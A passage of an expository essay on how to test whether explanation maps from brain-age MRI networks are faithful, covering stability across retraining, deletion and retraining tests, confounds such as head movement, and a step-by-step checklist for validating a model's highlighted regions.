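The list that Siegel and colleagues used is also doubtful. Walhovd's team measured 17 structures in 883 people from five samples. In four of the samples, every structure except the brain stem differed in volume with age. The list also has 17 entries and includes the brain stem, so it appears to contain every structure the team measured rather than only those that differed with age. *Improving Accuracy of Brainstem MRI Volumetry* likewise found no loss of brain stem volume with age in healthy people between 18 and 72. If a network ignores the brain stem, a faithful map of that network will correctly leave it out and so miss one possible match with the list.

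When a map and the literature disagree, the fault can lie with the explanation method, the network or the literature. In *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis*, for example, the cerebellum mattered more to the LRP maps than expected, which could have happened in three ways:

- LRP may have put relevance there by mistake, since the cerebellum's tight folds create many sharp borders.
- The networks may have used the cerebellum as a proxy for something else that changes with age.
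- The expectation may have been wrong. The cerebellum's cortex and white matter are both on the list of 17, so both probably differed with age in four of Walhovd's five samples.

An explanation can also agree with the literature by accident. If a network estimates age from the thickness of the cortex, but the explanation method marks the ventricles because of their contrast, the map will match the literature on ageing without showing what the network used.

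Even a faithful map that agrees with the literature gives little information about how one person's brain has changed. Brain-age networks usually train on one scan per person, so they learn how older people differ from younger people. *Stable individual differences dominate adult brain volume variation until later life* points out that someone with a small volume in an age-sensitive structure has not necessarily lost more tissue than others, because the structure may always have been small.

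### Training the network again

Stability is easier to check because it doesn't require a list of correct regions. *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (*Medical Image Analysis*, June 2026) tested seven metrics of explanation quality on eight explanation methods. It used scans from UK Biobank and the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), and covered several network designs and two tasks.

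The study tested which metrics give higher scores to explanations that agree with clinical evidence. It used three standards: voxel-based morphometry, which tests for differences in tissue voxel by voxel; associations with the volumes of whole regions; and radiologists' judgements. Many of the common metrics had almost no correlation with this evidence, and the network's design often distorted their scores. Only Robustness did well throughout. It measures how stable explanations are across networks trained from different random starting weights.

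This result is practical because any team with enough computing power can retrain its network. But all three standards measure plausibility, meaning agreement with anatomy or expert opinion, and not whether a map shows what a particular network used.

The most obvious objection is that a method which merely traces edges is perfectly stable. Let m be how much a network relies on a region, b a constant bias of the explanation method, and e random noise from the method that is unrelated to m. The region's score in the map is then s = m + b + e. Across networks trained from different starts,

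variance of s = variance of m + variance of e

The bias drops out because it is the same every time. A method can therefore become more stable by reducing its noise, which is an improvement, or by ignoring m, which makes it useless. Suppose that two networks predict age equally well, but the ventricles account for 60% of the prediction in one and 20% in the other:

| Share given to the ventricles | Network 1 | Network 2 | Difference |
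|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful map | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Map that traces edges | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The faithful map looks unstable because it is right about both networks. The edge map looks reliable and is wrong about both.

Guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised every weight in the model, so the method comes close to the edge map. According to *A multi-seed analysis for brain age estimation*, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM are the most widely used explanation methods, including for estimating brain age.

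The Haufe transformation gives models with the same predictions the same pattern, and that pattern should resemble morphometry. It would therefore also score highly on stability and on agreement with anatomy without showing what either network used. Something similar may explain part of the 2026 result.

Stability correlated with clinical agreement among the eight methods the study tested. The objection does not refute this finding, but it suggests that the correlation depends on which methods are compared. Adding a plain edge filter as a ninth method would be an easy way to find out how much.

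An explanation method can score well on robustness but less well on other qualities. *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (2026) scored 13 methods on 20 metrics. One of them, expected gradients, averages gradients over many reference images. An earlier benchmark had found that it best balanced faithfulness, robustness and simplicity, but on the cancer scans it did well mainly on robustness.

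Retraining on different people is a harder test than changing the starting weights. Munroe and colleagues found three studies that compared explanations from different sources of data, and all three concluded that the explanations were stable. In one, maps from ADNI and from a similar in-house dataset had a correlation of 0.59, so they shared only about a third of their variation (0.59² = 0.35). The correlation does not show whether the rest came from the networks or the explanation method.

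### Removing the marked tissue

Deletion tests the link between map and network more directly. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, describe the usual version for classifiers. Software removes the highest-scoring pixels step by step and averages the network's output over the L steps:

deletion score = (1/L) Σ_k f(image without its k highest-scoring pixels)

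A low score means the output fell quickly, as it should if the marked pixels mattered. For a brain-age network, a team would have to measure the increase in error instead, because removing tissue can raise or lower the predicted age.

Gevaert and colleagues remove at most 15% of the pixels to keep the altered image from differing too much from the training data. This problem could be worse in brain scans, because a blacked-out area looks like fluid. If a team blacks out the hippocampus, the network may respond as it would to severe shrinkage and predict a much older age, even if the hippocampus normally has little influence on its predictions.

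Scores can also depend on what replaces the removed pixels. Gevaert and colleagues cite earlier work in which zeros and random noise gave very different scores. In their own tests on eight datasets, different metrics seemed to measure different properties of the maps, and results on one dataset did not necessarily hold on another. They advise researchers to recalculate the metrics for each use.

ROAR (Remove And Retrain) avoids testing a network on unfamiliar images by training a new one on images with parts removed. Gevaert and colleagues reject this method for testing explanations of a particular model, because the new network can learn to use other parts of the image. Removing a region can also leave information about it in the image. If software blacks out each person's hippocampus along its exact outline, a network can still infer the volume of the hippocampus from the size of the hole.

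Correlated regions weaken both versions of the test. Suppose that two regions always have the same value and that either one predicts the target perfectly. One network uses only region 1 and another averages the two. Deleting a region means setting it to its average value. These are the R² values afterwards:

| Network | Region 1 deleted | Region 2 deleted | Either deleted, new network trained |
|---|---|---|---|
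| Uses region 1 only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Averages both | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

Without retraining, the test distinguishes the two networks but understates how much the second one relies on each region. Deleting half of its input leaves a prediction of y/2, with a squared error of a quarter of the target's variance, so R² falls by only 0.25. If a network averages k such regions, deleting one leaves an R² of 1 − 1/k². For ten regions that is 0.99, so a team could delete each region in turn and conclude that none of them mattered.

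With retraining, R² stays at 1 whichever network the team started with, so the result describes the data rather than the network. For instance, Mauri and colleagues' one-hemisphere age model was nearly as accurate as the unrestricted one. Siegel and colleagues were right to retrain when they blanked out the regions of their corrected targets, because they wanted to know where the information was, not what one network did with it.

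Deleting correlated regions together makes the test more sensitive. In the example, removing all ten regions lowers R² to 0. Replacing tissue with realistic content instead of leaving a hole also improves the test. Oh and Jin describe an experiment of this kind by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), whose networks detected a viral respiratory infection in chest X-rays. The explanation maps highlighted, among other things, the markers that label the left or right side of the body. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, so the networks did rely on the markers highlighted in the maps.

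### From a faithful map to a claim about the brain

The markers were unrelated to the infection, but they helped the networks predict it because the positive and negative X-rays came from different sources. The networks predicted well on held-out images but lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

Oh and Jin argue that the difficulty would remain even if the model's predictions were reliable everywhere. Reliability depends only on the predictions and the outcomes, and faithfulness only on the explanation and the model. Neither measure takes the phenomenon's causal or mechanistic structure as an input, so perfect scores on both would not supply the missing information about it.

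They support this with two harder cases. In one, a misleading feature accompanies the disease in every population that anyone can test. Their example is how patients are positioned for an X-ray. Head movement could mislead a model that predicts brain age in the same way, because older people tend to move more in the scanner and movement blurs the image. A network that used the blur would predict age well in every hospital, and a faithful map would mark wherever the blur was visible. More data of the same kind would not reveal the problem. Researchers would first have to suspect that movement mattered, then create scans that broke the pattern, for example by asking young volunteers to move.

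In the other case, the model agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input. Its internal steps can still differ from those of the phenomenon, just as one can compute (a + b)² by adding first or by working out a² + 2ab + b². A gradient map would be the same for both methods, because the slope of a function does not depend on how one computes it. A scientist whose model had the right structure would believe something true about the phenomenon, but only by luck, since a model with the wrong structure would have passed the same tests.

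Reliabilists, such as the philosopher Durán, hold that a good record of correct results can justify a belief without explaining why they are correct. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions. They agree that a doctor can reasonably believe that a patient is about 63 because the network's estimates are usually close, but they deny that the same record justifies a belief about what makes brains age.

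One could also build causal knowledge into the network, so that it can only combine its inputs in the way the brain is thought to. Oh and Jin reply that this knowledge comes from the network's designer, and that the network can still carry out each permitted step differently from the brain.

Their argument is convincing for claims about mechanism, but many claims in brain imaging are more modest. Suppose a team says only that the thickness of one fold carries information about age. If a network uses nothing but that fold and predicts age well in new people, the claim is true of the people tested, whatever the mechanism. Oh and Jin allow for such claims by excluding purely predictive regularities from what they call structure. When a network uses several regions, suppressors still complicate the inference that each region carries information about age.

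A map can at most suggest how the phenomenon might work, and even this needs outside support, such as an established theory, evidence from systems whose structure is known, or a possible experiment. Without that support, a faithful map describes only the network. For instance, if a map marks the fluid-filled ventricles, a researcher who knows the anatomy would look for the cause in the shrinking tissue around them.

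### An order of checks for a brain-age model

Suppose a team's network predicts age from T1-weighted scans, and its explanation maps mark the lateral ventricles and the short insular gyrus. The team should test the explanation method on a task where the true location is known before interpreting either region. If the method passes, an unexpected region in the age maps is less likely to be an error of the method.

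1. Test the network on people from other hospitals and scanners, and check whether its predictions follow head movement among people of the same age. If it predicts poorly, the maps are not worth interpreting as evidence about ageing.

2. Choose corrected targets that resemble the doubtful findings in size and contrast. The thickness of the short insular gyrus is a natural choice for one, and the volume of the lateral ventricle for the other. Add the brightness of the putamen, whose map should leave the ventricles nearly blank. If a target is easier to predict than age, random noise in its values can bring R² down to the same level. Age affects many regions at once, so the team should also include an artificial disease with two sites and require the map to mark both.

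3. Train the networks for these targets in the same way as the age network. Siegel and colleagues did not quite do this: their maximum learning rate, which limits the size of each training step, was 0.01 for age and 0.0001 for the corrected targets. A method that works on one kind of network may not work as well on the other.

4. Fix the method's settings and a pass mark before looking at the age maps. The team might require the right region to rank in the top three in 95% of scans, with strong distant marks in fewer than 5%. By the published figures, SmoothGrad would pass on the insular gyrus and LRP would fail. SmoothGrad would fail on the postcentral gyrus because of its distant marks, so a team interested in that fold would need more caution. If no method passes on the insular target, the team should drop the insular finding, however stable or plausible it looks.

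5. Make age maps for the original network, for four more trained from different starting weights, and for one with random weights. A mark that also appears with random weights probably comes from the image or the method. If the insular mark appears for only two of the five trained networks, the networks may really differ, and the team should report that instead of averaging it away.

6. Replace the marked regions with tissue from people of other ages, without retraining, and measure the rise in error. Do the same with unmarked regions of similar size and contrast, since the joins may disturb the network by themselves. Replace the ventricles both alone and together with the tissue around them. Then blank out the same regions with one fixed mask for everyone and train new networks, to learn whether the rest of the brain contains the same information.

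7. Compare the maps with a list of regions written down in advance, at the same level of detail as the atlas and without structures that do not differ with age. Score an edge filter against the same list. If the filter does as well as the maps, the match is no evidence for them.

8. Test the surviving hypothesis without the network. For the insular gyrus, the team could measure its thickness with standard software in people scanned several years apart. If it thins as they get older, the finding no longer depends on the map. A causal claim would need more than this, because thinning could be a result of some other change in the ageing brain.
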